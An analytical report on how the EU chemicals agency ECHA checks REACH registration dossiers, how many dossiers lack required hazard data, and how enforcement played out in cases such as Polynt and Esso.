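In April 2025 the Commission met national officials to discuss changes that would bring Annex XI closer to what companies and animal-welfare groups want. It proposed to remove the general duty to confirm negative in vitro results and to let ECHA request an adaptation instead of a standard study. It also proposed to delete the requirement that alternative data be adequate for classification or risk assessment. HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust strongly opposed that deletion and warned that companies would declare hazards absent on too little evidence, but they supported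 clearer requirements for read-across.

The environmental groups' objection to the deletion is persuasive, because data that can't support a classification or a risk assessment are of little use to a regulator. That does not mean companies should always confirm negative results in animals. Regulators already accept validated in vitro tests as the default for skin irritation, and the groups favour adding more such methods to the standard requirements. Companies would then know in advance which test to run and would not have to argue for an exception.

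The Commission's June 2026 roadmap for phasing out animal tests sets 2029 as the date for adopting or proposing the legal changes needed for its short-term actions. These actions include replacing some animal tests for acute oral toxicity and skin allergy. According to Čavoški and colleagues, the roadmap sets no firm date for ending animal testing, and its specific plans for changing the law mostly concern environmental hazards rather than human health.

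## How ECHA checks a dossier before and after sale

A company can sell its chemical once its dossier has passed the completeness check under Article 20. ECHA examines the quality of the data only later, in compliance checks under Article 41, and more than three quarters of registrations have never had one.

### The completeness check

ECHA normally has three weeks for the completeness check, but it had three months for old chemicals if companies filed in the last two months before a registration deadline. The law does not let it judge the quality of studies at this stage, and three weeks would hardly be enough to evaluate dozens of them anyway.

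In the early years, software did almost all of this work. It checked whether the required fields contained text, and companies could run the same program before they submitted. A company could therefore pass by filling the fields with almost anything. ECHA once argued before its own Board of Appeal that Article 20 did not allow it to check more than this. In June 2016 it nevertheless added checks by staff to stop dossiers that contained what an ECHA presentation called "manifestly irrelevant data".

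Software still screens every dossier and flags some for staff. ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) lists six areas that staff examine: the substance's identity, waivers, proposals to test on vertebrates, the chemical safety report, reasons for opting out of a joint submission, and the extra requirements for substances in nanoparticle form.

Staff treat a dossier as incomplete if, for example, the company has written "not available" where the chemical's name should be. A waiver must give a reason that REACH allows. A company that claims a test is technically impossible must name the method it tried and the property of the chemical that prevented the test. Staff also look for any supporting information that the waiver refers to. Under changes set out in ECHA's *Revised completeness check to be launched in April 2020* (2019), they check that the safety report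 contains an exposure scenario for every use in the dossier, if the chemical's hazards require one.

A complete dossier can still lack a required study. If ECHA has ordered a company to run a test, the company can update its dossier before the test is finished by entering a sentence that promises the results later and cites the decision number. Companies can also use read-across, which replaces a study with data on a similar chemical. They enter read-across arguments as study records, not as waivers, so these arguments fall outside the six areas unless they form part of a proposal for a new animal test. Before sale, staff therefore check the reasons for omitting a study but generally not the reasons for using read-across, which is much more common.

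ECHA may be able to make its completeness checks more thorough without a change in the law. In *Decisions of the Echa Board of Appeal*, Fasey and Bolzonello note that the Board has not decided how much technical detail a completeness check may cover before it becomes an assessment of quality. They think there is arguably room for deeper scrutiny.

### Results of the completeness check

ECHA reports these figures for 2025, which cover both new registrations and updates.

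| Completeness checks in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Dossiers received | 13,978 |
| Share that staff checked manually | 31% (about 4,300) |
| Requests to update a dossier | 639 |
| Positive decisions | 13,600 |
| Negative decisions | 151 |

About 1% of the decisions were negative, some of them only because the company had not paid the fee. ECHA had expected 900 requests for updates. The 2024 figures were similar. ECHA received 13,470 dossiers that year, and 669 failed at the first attempt, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA publishes 2024 annual work report*.

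Companies had more trouble when the manual checks were new. Teknoscienze's *REACH NEWS* reported that staff examined 1,653 dossiers in the first months after June 2016 and sent back 329, or 20%. Problems with the substance's identity affected 180 dossiers, and poor reasons for waivers affected 136. Companies corrected 95% of the returned dossiers at the second attempt. In 2025, the share sent back was at most about 15%, assuming all 639 requests followed manual checks. Companies may have learned what staff look for, which improves the paperwork but not necessarily the studies.

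### The compliance check, step by step

ECHA can open a compliance check on any dossier at any time, and can examine all of it or only certain endpoints. The law gives priority to some dossiers, including those from companies that opted out of submitting data jointly. In 2025 ECHA also concentrated on the more serious hazards of high-volume chemicals and on substances it already suspected of being harmful, according to CIRS Group. ECHA uses the tonnages and uses that companies have declared to help set priorities, so an out-of-date dossier can make a substance look less urgent than it is.

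The table combines the legal time limits with the typical durations in ECHA's *How to act in dossier evaluation* (2022) and *Dossier Evaluation* (2023).

| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the dossier; draft a decision or close the case | ECHA | Up to 12 months |
| Comment on the draft | Registrants | 30 days |
| Consider the comments and revise the draft | ECHA | Usually 3–9 months |
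| Propose amendments | Member States | 30 days |
| Agree on any proposed amendments | Member State Committee | Up to 75 days, including referral |
| Appeal against the final decision | Registrants | Within 3 months |
| Supply the missing data | Registrants | By the date in the decision |
| Examine the new data | ECHA | Starts after that date |

ECHA first checks that the company has identified its substance correctly, because a study of the wrong material would be useless. It then compares the data with the requirements for the company's tonnage band and tests the scientific case for each adaptation. If it finds a gap, it sends one draft decision to all the registrants that have to fill the gap.

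The companies have 30 days to comment, preferably together. They can point out errors or send new studies, but they can't object that filling the gap would be disproportionate. As Fasey and Bolzonello (2020) explain in a companion article, that would amount to challenging the requirements of REACH. A company can still argue that it has a valid adaptation.

A company can also avoid a request for more data if it stops making or importing the substance when it receives ECHA's draft decision. ECHA then cancels its registration and asks it for nothing more. If the company waits until the final decision to stop, it must still supply the data.

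The law sets no deadline for ECHA to consider the comments, as ECHA acknowledges in the procedure for its Member State Committee. The draft decision then goes to the national authorities. If none of them proposes an amendment, ECHA adopts the decision. Otherwise, the companies can comment on the proposals, and the Committee has 60 days to agree unanimously. If it does not, the Commission makes the decision.

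When ECHA takes the full 12 months to write a draft decision, it typically adopts the final one 17 to 23 months after the check began. If Member States disagree and the Committee has to resolve the dispute, the process can take another two and a half months. For example, if ECHA opened a check in January 2025, it might adopt the decision in late 2026. If it allowed two years for the tests, it would start examining the results in late 2028, almost four years after the check began, and the company could keep selling the chemical throughout.

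After the final decision, the companies have 90 days to agree on who will do each test, as they do for testing proposals. An appeal suspends only the contested requests, and the company must still meet the others on time. If the Board of Appeal upholds a contested request, it sets a new deadline.

Some companies respond to a decision by submitting another adaptation instead of doing the test. ECHA gives no opinion on such plans before the deadline, so a company that chooses read-across may learn only years later that it should have done the test.

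The follow-up can end in three ways. If the new data meet the requirement, ECHA closes the case and informs the Member States and the Commission, which can then use the data to classify or restrict the chemical. If the company has sent relevant data but a gap remains, ECHA can draft a new decision, and the procedure starts again from the comments stage. If the company has sent nothing relevant, ECHA refers the case to the national authorities for enforcement.

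In 2025 ECHA concluded 190 full compliance checks, adopted 208 final decisions (many from checks begun earlier) and completed the follow-up on 180. It had planned 200 of each, and blamed the two shortfalls on changes in its teams' capacity and on IT problems.

### Auditing the studies themselves

Even in a compliance check, ECHA works mainly from the company's study summaries and usually does not check the laboratory itself. The summaries must contain enough detail for ECHA staff to assess a study without the full report. Staff can tell from a summary that a study was too short or left out an organ, but they are much less likely to learn that the laboratory lost samples or altered results.

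To prevent this, REACH relies on good laboratory practice (GLP), a set of rules on how laboratories plan, carry out and record studies. The rules apply to toxicity and environmental toxicity tests done since June 2008. When ECHA or a Member State doubts that a laboratory followed them, ECHA can request a study audit, in which national GLP inspectors compare the study report with the laboratory's original records.

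ECHA requested 12 study audits in 2025, more than the handful it had planned. It requested one because of a specific concern and chose the other 11 at random. Random audits can deter misconduct because no laboratory knows which study will be audited, but 11 are too few to measure how common misconduct is. If one study in 20 had a serious fault, 11 random audits would have a 57% chance of missing every faulty study.

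### From 5% to 20%

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. In June 2019 the Commission and ECHA announced a plan to scrutinise all registrations by 2027, with many more compliance checks (European Commission, 2019). *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (European Commission, 2020) then raised the minimum to 20%. ECHA had until 31 December 2023 to reach 20% for registrations of 100 tonnes or more a year, and has until 31 December 2027 for smaller ones.

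The Commission raised the minimum because its own reviews, ECHA's reports and a German study indicated that many dossiers probably broke the rules. It chose 20% as a share that ECHA could realistically check with its resources. According to the recitals, the percentage applies to dossiers that ECHA had received by the 2018 deadline, but the article itself does not include that limit.

ECHA announced that it had met the target by the end of 2023, when it had checked 21% of full registrations and about 30% of those at 100 tonnes or more (JD Supra, 2024). The second deadline looks harder to meet. By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 23% overall and 34% of the high-volume registrations, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). If about half of all registrations are at 100 tonnes or more, as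 the dossier counts for the three registration deadlines suggest, ECHA had checked only about 12% of the low-volume ones.

The rise from 5% to 20% probably overstates how much more checking ECHA did. Shortly before the 2019 plan, CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers* put the number of dossiers checked at just over 2,700. By the end of 2023 the total was about 15,000, although ECHA covered only some 1,750 registrations that year. The most likely explanation is that the later figures include every company relying on the shared data that ECHA examined, while the earlier figure included far fewer.

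### Screening chemicals in groups

The 2019 plan also changed how ECHA chooses what to check. ECHA now screens registered substances, often in groups with similar structures, and sorts them by what should happen next. If the evidence of harm is already strong enough, the authorities can move straight to controls (European Commission, 2019). ECHA opens a compliance check if it needs more data, and leaves the rest alone for now.

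CIRS Group's *2020 compliance check results* quotes Bjorn Hansen, then ECHA's executive director, as saying, "By checking chemicals in groups, we continue our assessment at full speed". Grouping also suits how companies fill in dossiers. If five related solvents rely on one rat study by read-across, ECHA can assess the read-across argument once and see which of the five it fails for.

In 2025 ECHA screened 119 substances that had newly passed 100 tonnes a year, either through new registrations or growth in volume. It found that 18 of them might need an official hazard classification or a restriction. It also looked more closely at six groups as candidates for restriction and concluded that three needed no further controls for now.

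Screening is much quicker than a compliance check but does not replace one. ECHA uses it to decide where missing data would matter most. A substance that ECHA sets aside may still have a dossier with many gaps, and if companies have left out evidence of a hazard, ECHA has less information to screen.

### How long it would take to check everything

By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of those submitted. That implies a total of about 68,500, with about 52,400 still unchecked. In 2025, its 214 compliance checks, 24 of them limited to particular points, covered nearly 1,200 registrations. At that rate, checking the rest would take about 44 years.

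Other assumptions give very different answers. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026) reports that ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers between 2021 and 2025. At about 2,000 a year, checking the remaining registrations would take 26 years. But the running total of checked registrations rose by only 600 in 2025, half the number checked that year, presumably because ECHA had checked some of them before or had changed its counting. At 600 a year, it would take 87 years.

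All three estimates leave out new registrations. Companies file about 3,800 initial registrations a year, three times as many as ECHA checked in 2025, so at the current pace ECHA would never finish checking them all.

These figures are a crude measure of oversight, mainly because registrations are the wrong unit. If 40 companies share one set of hazard data, one check covers the data for all 40, while a check on a chemical with one registrant adds only one to the total. A new company that joins a group ECHA has already checked adds little that needs checking. ECHA could raise its percentage quickly by choosing chemicals with many registrants, even if others were more dangerous.

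Counting substances avoids that problem but makes the backlog look worse. The 2025 checks covered 196 substances, and companies had registered more than 21,500 by the 2018 deadline. At that pace, checking each substance once would take about 110 years. However, some of those substances are intermediates that ECHA does not check, and many others are low-volume chemicals that require few studies.

ECHA doesn't try to check every dossier, and the order in which it checks them matters more than the total. It has covered 34.5% of substances above 100 tonnes a year, which are used in large amounts and have the strictest legal data requirements. If its screening reliably picks out the chemicals with the most worrying gaps, the remaining two thirds should have less serious ones. The screening's reliability is hard to verify without also checking a random sample of the dossiers ECHA passed over.

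A dossier may need another check later, because ECHA may have looked at only a few endpoints, and the company may since have increased its tonnage or found new uses for the chemical. ECHA also has to divide its staff between follow-up and other work. Between 2021 and 2025 it issued 1,198 decisions asking for 6,693 pieces of information, and CIRS Group's summary mentions a backlog in following them up. Doing more checks now will give ECHA more test results to assess several years later.

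## How many dossiers lack required data

Nobody knows exactly what share of REACH dossiers lack required data. The best evidence covers high-volume chemicals and comes from two German agencies, which applied the same method to every dossier in a tonnage band. In 2015 they reported at least one clear gap in 58% of dossiers. They later covered more dossiers and examined companies' justifications more closely, and found about a third non-compliant, a third compliant and a third unclear. ECHA finds gaps in a larger share of the dossiers it checks, as many as 93% in 2021, but it chooses dossiers where it expects problems.

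### ECHA's results since 2013

In the table, a check counts as finding a gap if ECHA drafted a decision asking for more data.

| Year | Checks concluded | Checks that found a gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 928 | about 566 | 61% |
| 2016 | 184 | 168 | 91% |
| 2017 | 222 | 151 | 68% |
| 2018 | 286 | 211 | 74% |
| 2020 | 271 | 240 | 89% |
| 2021, full checks only | 300 | 280 | 93% |

The 2013 figures come from *REACH Evaluation Report 2013*. The next two rows come from ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2017 and 2018). The 2018 figures are from an ECHA announcement that Wired-Gov republished as *REACH data compliance needs to improve* (2019), and the last two rows are from CIRS Group and CIRS's *2021 Compliance Check Results* (2022).

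A dossier that ECHA closes without a request may still have gaps, because ECHA also takes no action when it thinks requesting new data would be disproportionate. Conversely, some draft decisions never become final. ECHA dropped 38 in 2017 after relevant new data arrived or the company's circumstances changed.

ECHA's headline figures for more recent years don't give a failure rate. In 2023 it carried out 301 checks and sent companies 251 final decisions, JD Supra reports, but many of those decisions came from checks begun a year or more earlier. From 2021 to 2025, it checked more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions. That ratio, about 12%, can understate the failure rate because one decision can cover many companies. ECHA requested 6,693 items over the same period, or 5.6 per decision, up from 4.9 in 2017.

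### How selection raises the failure rate

Suppose 300 of 1,000 dossiers have a serious gap, and ECHA's screening flags 240 of those (80%) and 70 of the 700 sound dossiers (10%). If ECHA then checks all 310 flagged dossiers, it finds serious gaps in 77% of them, although only 30% of all dossiers have one.

ECHA has warned readers about this since at least 2013. It wrote that the 91% for 2016 "merely reflects the effectiveness of the screening and selection of dossiers". Its staff also review the candidates by hand before opening a check. In 2017 they reviewed 315 and dropped 96, about half of those because the substance was a low priority for regulation.

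Changes in ECHA's methods also make it hard to compare years. From 2011 to 2014 most checks looked at one part of a dossier, such as the substance's identity, and a typical decision asked for one or two items. Since 2015 ECHA has concentrated on substances it suspects are harmful and on eight of the more demanding requirements. A full check is more likely to find a gap than a narrow one, so the rise from 61% to 91% doesn't mean that dossiers got worse.

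The fall to 68% in 2017 may reflect a change in which dossiers were checked, so it doesn't show that dossiers improved. In 2016, about two thirds of the suspect dossiers came from the list of substances awaiting evaluation by Member States, or from earlier work and tips that had already raised doubts. In 2017, 83% of candidates came from ECHA's own screening of substances whose priority was uncertain, which may have turned up more sound dossiers.

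In its early years, ECHA chose some dossiers at random. Between 2008 and 2010 it checked 105 dossiers and adopted only 12 decisions. But those figures can't be used to estimate the share of all dossiers that lack required data, because ECHA mixed the random picks with ones it suspected of problems and was still working out its procedures.

In Britain, six of the 13 checks that HSE completed in 2025 (46%) led to requests for more data. This is only a rough comparison. The sample is small, and all the dossiers were for less than 100 tonnes a year, where companies have fewer requirements to meet. That could explain much of the difference from ECHA's rates.

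### The studies most often missing

The table gives the outcome for each of ECHA's eight priority endpoints in the 147 full checks that led to a draft decision in 2016.

| Endpoint | Dossiers for which ECHA requested data | Share of the 147 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the unborn | 125 | 85% |
| Genetic damage | 106 | 72% |
| Reproduction | 88 | 60% |
| Long-term toxicity to aquatic life | 79 | 54% |
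| Repeated doses | 63 | 43% |
| Breakdown in the environment | 63 | 43% |
| Build-up in living things | 26 | 18% |
| Cancer | 0 | 0% |

These shares are far higher than they would be for all dossiers, because they cover only dossiers that ECHA selected and then found deficient. The ranking is more informative. Effects on the unborn, genetic damage, reproduction and long-term aquatic toxicity also topped the list in 2017. Several of these endpoints require long animal studies, which companies often replace with read-across. Effects on the unborn may rank first partly because companies at 1,000 tonnes or more need the study in two species, and the data can be deficient for either one.

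REACH requires a cancer study only in limited circumstances, so a dossier can comply without one. The zero for cancer therefore doesn't mean that companies had supplied cancer studies.

ECHA also counted every request in its final decisions up to the end of 2017, about 2,586 in all. Of these, 37% concerned human health, 26% environmental toxicity and behaviour, 16% the identity of the substance, 14% the chemical safety report, and 7% physical and chemical properties. In 2016, 21 checks dealt only with identity.

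According to CIRS Group, ECHA's June 2026 report describes a severe lack of toxicological data on nanoforms (versions of a substance made of extremely small particles), and most of the companies concerned have not met their obligations.

### The German screening of high-volume dossiers

For the German Environment Agency (UBA), the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) started with 1,932 dossiers for phase-in substances at 1,000 tonnes or more a year and was able to judge 1,814 of them (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, *REACH Compliance*, 2015). It included only dossiers from lead registrants and from companies that had registered alone, to avoid counting a group's shared data more than once.

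They looked at eight endpoints. Three concerned health: genetic damage, repeated-dose toxicity, and reproductive toxicity, including effects on the unborn. The other five were biological breakdown, chemical breakdown, build-up in living things, toxicity to wildlife, and environmental exposure. This list partly overlaps with ECHA's eight priorities.

For each endpoint, the researchers drew up a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to one of four results. For a toxicity study, it worked roughly like this:

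- If the dossier contained a suitable study of the registered substance, done by an accepted method, the endpoint was compliant.
- If the company had proposed to do the study, the result was "testing proposal".
- If the company relied on read-across or a waiver that the tree could not settle, the endpoint was "complex".
- If the dossier had neither an adequate study nor an acceptable reason for its absence, the endpoint was non-compliant.

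A dossier counted as non-compliant if even one endpoint was non-compliant, as complex if none was but at least one was undecided, and as compliant only if it met the requirements for every endpoint.

On this basis, 1,043 dossiers (58%) were non-compliant, 770 (42%) were complex, and one was compliant. Most of the non-compliant dossiers fell short on only one or two endpoints. Commonly, the company had tested a material that did not match the registered substance, or the laboratory had not followed the appropriate test guideline.

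Many companies in the complex group had used legal adaptations that the researchers had not yet checked for validity, so this result does not show that 1,813 of 1,814 companies had broken the law. A complex dossier could also turn out to have several gaps.

The screening was also less thorough than a compliance check. The researchers worked from the entries in the dossiers, and companies had no formal chance to reply, which they get before ECHA adopts a decision. The project matched tested materials to registered substances by name and registry number, so a company that had tested the right chemical but recorded it badly could fail. The German figure is still a better guide to the general state of high-volume dossiers than ECHA's rates, because the researchers did not select dossiers for suspected faults.

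### How small gaps add up

A dossier can fail even if nearly all of its data are in order. Suppose a company has to satisfy eight endpoints, each with an independent 10% chance of a gap. The chance that all eight are in order is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so 57% of such dossiers would have at least one gap.

| Chance of a gap at each endpoint | Dossiers with at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
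| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 83% |

The result for a 10% rate per endpoint is almost the same as the 58% that Springer and colleagues reported. Under the same assumptions, 93% of the failing dossiers would have only one or two gaps, which is consistent with their finding that most failing dossiers did. This doesn't prove that the real rate per endpoint was 10%, because some endpoints are much harder to satisfy than others.

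The gaps are also unlikely to be independent. A company that skimps on one study may skimp on the next, and a mistake about the identity of the substance can spoil every study in the dossier. If gaps cluster, fewer dossiers fail. With the same average number of gaps per dossier, the share that fail could range from 10%, if the same 10% of dossiers have all the gaps, to 80%, if no dossier has more than one.

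This makes the single compliant dossier less surprising. If a researcher could judge each endpoint compliant in 40% of dossiers, and the results were independent, about one dossier in 1,500 would pass on all eight endpoints.

Companies that register larger tonnages must meet more requirements, so they have more ways to fall short. In its checks up to 2017, ECHA found gaps in 31% of dossiers at 1–10 tonnes, 63% at 10–100 tonnes, 77% at 100–1,000 tonnes and 69% above that. The way ECHA selected dossiers could explain part of the pattern, and it had checked only 172 in the two lowest bands.

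The failure rate per dossier is more useful for checking whether companies have met their legal duties, because any gap matters. The rate per endpoint is better for judging how much is known about chemicals, since a dossier missing one study out of eight still contains a lot of information, though the missing study may be the one that would have revealed the main hazard.

### The later German work

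BfR then examined the undecided cases, as *REACH Compliance Project* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) describes. The institute checked whether companies' waivers and adaptations met the formal conditions in the annexes. Where formal criteria could not decide a case, it analysed the data in more depth, including the weight-of-evidence arguments it had previously set aside.

The institute also compared lead registrants' dossiers with those of the companies sharing their data, to see whether they were all registering the same substance. They usually were when the substance had one main constituent, but the institute found considerable inconsistencies when it had several. For most substances of variable or partly unknown composition, such as complex reaction products, the dossiers did not contain enough comparable information to tell.

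By 2018 the German agencies had results for about 3,800 dossiers. According to the plan ECHA drew up with the Commission, a third met the information requirements, a third probably did not, and it was unclear whether the rest did. The plan describes all 3,800 as covering substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, but companies had registered only 2,495 substances in that band by the end of 2017. The total probably also includes dossiers from the 100–1,000 tonne band, to which the agencies had extended their work.

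The two studies covered different sets of dossiers and treated adaptations differently, so the fall from 58% to a third is not evidence that companies had improved their dossiers. The results are also difficult to reconcile. If all 1,043 failures from the first study still stood, only about 220 of the roughly 2,000 additional dossiers could have failed, which is surprisingly few. BfR may have reversed some of its earlier judgements after a closer look, or changed how it combined the results for separate endpoints.

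If the later figures are taken at face value, between one third and two thirds of dossiers lack required data, depending on how many of the unclear cases were in breach.

### How NGOs, industry and ECHA read the figures

Environmental groups treat the German results as evidence of widespread lawbreaking. When EEB published a report on the evaluation system in February 2019, Food Packaging Forum mentioned it alongside BfR's earlier finding that most dossiers were "not compliant with the legal information requirements of REACH". That description fits the 2015 result but is stronger than the 2018 one supports, since only a third of dossiers had probably failed. It could still be right if enough of the unclear cases were also non-compliant.

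ECHA is more careful about the numbers but just as critical of the dossiers. Its announcement of the 2018 results, reproduced in CIRS's *ECHA Asks Registrants to Improve REACH Data Compliance*, refers to important safety information missing from most of the dossiers "that ECHA checks", so the claim doesn't cover unchecked dossiers. In their plan, ECHA and the Commission still called the German findings a "substantial concern" and judged them consistent with ECHA's own experience over ten years.

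Companies often contest ECHA's findings or try to answer them with new information. In 2016, 84% of the registrants that received a draft decision commented on it, and 65% did so in 2017. Industry has also drawn up plans for companies to update their dossiers voluntarily, according to CIRS Group's summary of the 2020 results. The complaint that ECHA's standards for adaptations are unpredictable has some merit in complex cases, but it is a weaker defence for a company that tested the wrong material.

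### Whether the dossiers have improved

Individual dossiers improve after ECHA checks them. In 2016 ECHA followed up on its earlier decisions and found that 565 endpoints, or 92% of those it had faulted, now met the requirements. In 2017 the figure was 639 endpoints, or 85%, including studies that companies had proposed.

ECHA judged 70% of the 241 replies it received in 2025 to be sufficient, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). Although this latest figure looks worse, it is compatible with no decline, because a reply usually has to cover several endpoints. If companies satisfied 92% of requests and each reply covered five independent requests, only 66% of replies would be fully sufficient.

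A letter from ECHA can prompt companies to update their dossiers without a formal check. In 2016 ECHA wrote to companies about 270 substances that the authorities had shortlisted for scrutiny, and companies updated 40% of the dossiers within four months. ECHA considered this efficient, though an update doesn't necessarily supply missing data.

It is much harder to say whether dossiers in general have improved, because descriptions of ECHA's June 2026 report give different impressions. Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026), a summary on an EU website, mentions improvements in the quality of dossiers. ECHA's announcement, as republished by Certifico (2026), lists the availability and quality of data among the continuing challenges, and CIRS Group's summary refers to substantial non-compliance in many dossiers. All three descriptions could be true if dossiers have improved from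 a low starting point.

ECHA's yearly failure rates can't show whether dossiers have improved, because better screening raises the rates even as dossiers improve. The most direct test would be to repeat the German screening on today's dossiers with the same decision trees. The 2015 results cover dossiers companies had submitted by March 2014, before most of ECHA's checks and before its staff began checking waivers by hand.

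### Effects on hazard classification

New data are most useful if they change how people handle a chemical. Companies classify the hazards of their own substances, but the EU can also set a harmonised classification, which every supplier must use. A substance that harms unborn children, for example, may need a new warning label and be restricted under other laws.

Between 2012 and 2017, ECHA flagged 73 cases as candidates for a harmonised classification after reviewing data it had requested or approved. Of these, 51 followed companies' own testing proposals and 22 followed compliance checks. About 690 compliance checks had ended with satisfactory data by then, so roughly 3% of those checks led to a flag, compared with 9% for testing proposals.

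The difference is understandable. Companies mostly propose long studies of repeated doses or effects on the unborn, which can reveal serious hazards. Many early compliance checks concerned the substance's identity or simple physical properties, and filling gaps in that information seldom uncovers a new hazard.

Compliance checks led to six flags in the five years to 2016 and 16 in 2017 alone. By then ECHA had begun to consider more systematically whether new data called for further regulation, so it may have been flagging cases it would previously have passed over. Its shift towards more serious hazards probably explains little of the increase, because the first results from that strategy arrived only at the end of 2017.

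A flag also only starts a separate procedure, and ECHA's figures do not show how the 73 cases ended. The figures also exclude companies that changed their own classification after a new study. Product Safety Letter reports that ECHA identified 15% of the 2025 cases as possibly needing risk management measures, but such measures include more than classification.

Substance evaluation, in which Member States investigate a suspected risk, has a clearer record. Member States evaluated 264 chemicals between 2012 and 2019 and needed more information on 181 of them, according to Teknoscienze's *In 2019, ECHA increased the number of checks carried out*. About a third of the 181 needed risk management, and 41 needed a harmonised classification. The authorities already suspected these chemicals, so a higher rate of problems would be expected.

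CIRS Group reports that the EU added or revised 202 harmonised classifications between 2021 and 2025, including 63 in the top two categories for cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. Some of these classifications may be based on studies that ECHA demanded in compliance checks, but the published totals do not separate them from those based on existing data.

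## What happens when a company does not supply missing data

A company that ignores ECHA's demand for data normally keeps its registration and can go on selling the chemical. ECHA can find that the dossier breaks the law, but only national authorities can punish the company. By contrast, an importer that never registered is selling illegally from the start.

If a company sends nothing relevant by the deadline in the final decision, ECHA sends a failure-to-respond notice to the national authorities, with a copy to the company. If the reply is relevant but inadequate, ECHA can draft a new decision instead. In both cases, according to its practical guide for companies, ECHA invites the national authorities to consider enforcement.

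| Who | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| ECHA | Order missing data; decide whether the reply is adequate; cancel a registration on certain formal grounds | Fine the company, or cancel its registration for ignoring the order |
| National authorities | Inspect, fine or prosecute the company; in some countries, stop its sales | Overrule ECHA's finding about the dossier |
| The company | Appeal; offer other evidence in place of a study; leave the market | Escape a final order by stopping production afterwards |

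### One dossier from 2014 to 2024

Polynt, an Italian company, made a chemical that keeps car cables flexible. The dates below come from the EU General Court's 2024 ruling in *Polynt v ECHA*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2014 | Polynt files a dossier for more than 1,000 tonnes a year |
| 19 December 2014 | ECHA finds the dossier complete, and Polynt may manufacture |
| 30 November 2016 | ECHA checks the quality of the data |
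| 18 December 2017 | ECHA orders a 90-day toxicity study and several others |
| 3 January 2019 | The 90-day study is due; Polynt submits a read-across argument instead |
| 28 February 2019 | ECHA tells Polynt that the argument is not good enough |
| 3 May 2019 | Polynt reports that it has stopped production |
| 30 June 2020 | ECHA formally confirms the gap and informs the Italian authorities |
| 9 November 2021 | ECHA's Board of Appeal dismisses Polynt's appeal |
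| 11 September 2024 | The General Court rules on Polynt's challenge |

Polynt could make and sell the chemical for more than four years without an adequate 90-day study. It said it stopped production because a fire at a supplier's plant cut off an ingredient it could not replace. The Italian authorities received ECHA's formal finding almost 18 months after the missed deadline and more than a year after production ended.

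Polynt argued that it no longer owed the study because, under Article 50, ECHA may request "no further information" from a company that has stopped making a substance. The General Court held that this rules out new requests but does not cancel earlier ones. Otherwise a company could ignore an order for years and then escape it by stopping production, at the expense of competitors that had met their obligations. The judges added that the chemical was still in use in people's cars.

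The follow-up can take even longer. ECHA's *Decision taken under Article 42(1) of the REACH Regulation* (2020) concerns an organic peroxide for which data were due in October 2017. ECHA issued the decision in June 2020, after examining an update the company had submitted that February.

A company that wants to avoid paying for a study does better to leave the market early. ECHA's *Invalidation of your registration* (2024), a letter to an Estonian company, shows how quickly a company can do this. ECHA sent the company a draft decision on a testing proposal on 30 April 2024. On 15 May, the company reported that it had stopped making and importing the substance, and its registration ended the same day. A company that leaves this way must register again to return, and may then have to help pay for the studies done while it was away.

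### The Esso case

ECHA used to handle inadequate replies more informally, by sending the national authorities a letter called a statement of non-compliance. Esso Raffinage, a French company, challenged one of these letters in a case that lasted almost six years.

In November 2012 ECHA gave Esso a year to supply a study of a substance's effects on unborn rabbits. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 January 2021*, Esso responded on the last day with other evidence that had required no animal tests. ECHA found this evidence unconvincing. In April 2015 it told the French environment ministry that Esso had broken the law and asked the ministry to enforce its 2012 decision.

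The General Court of the European Union (2018) annulled the letter in case T-283/15. The judges held that ECHA had in effect made a binding decision without following the required procedure, which lets the company comment and Member States propose changes. Germany appealed, supported by France and the Netherlands. It argued that the letter was only advice and that national authorities should decide what to do about it. ECHA had lost the case but sided with Esso against the appeal.

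The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in case C-471/18 P and settled three points about ECHA's role:

- ECHA alone decides whether a dossier complies, except when Member States disagree and the Commission takes over. Its finding binds the national authority, which can choose only the type and size of the penalty.
- ECHA must examine whatever the company sends, even if it asked for an animal study and received something else. The judges held that the last-resort rule on animal tests still applies after ECHA has ordered one.
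- If ECHA then finds the reply inadequate, it must say so in a formal decision.

Germany had warned that this would leave potentially dangerous chemicals on sale during a long procedure. The judges answered that the procedure would not go on indefinitely, because ECHA can make a definitive finding. They were right, but Polynt's case suggests that Germany had reason to worry. A company can gain many months by sending a weak argument, as long as it is relevant enough to need an answer.

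The Court of Justice also noted that, under Article 5, a company may continue making or selling a substance only if it meets its registration duty. Read literally, this means a company has no right to sell once ECHA has definitively found fault with its dossier. But the judges left enforcement to the national authorities, so in practice the company can carry on until one of them acts.

Neither court decided whether Esso's evidence could replace the rabbit study. The final judgment came more than ten years after ECHA opened its check in July 2010.

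### When ECHA can cancel a registration

Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions* summarises a paper that ECHA wrote for an expert group of Commission and national officials. In it, ECHA says that current law does not allow it to revoke the registration of a company that fails to comply with a final evaluation decision. The Commission proposed giving ECHA that power, and the campaign group ChemSec (2025) welcomed the plan, but the proposal failed along with the wider reform in April 2026.

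ECHA can cancel a registration in other circumstances:

- The company has stopped making or importing the substance after receiving a draft decision.
- The company no longer exists.
- The company is under EU sanctions. Chemycal reports that these revocations are temporary, and ECHA restores the registration if the EU lifts the sanctions.
- The company is no longer in the EU. After Brexit ECHA revoked about 2,900 British registrations, or 3% of the total, according to Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *2,900 UK REACH registrations revoked*.
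- The dossier turns out to be incomplete, and the company does not fill the gap in time.

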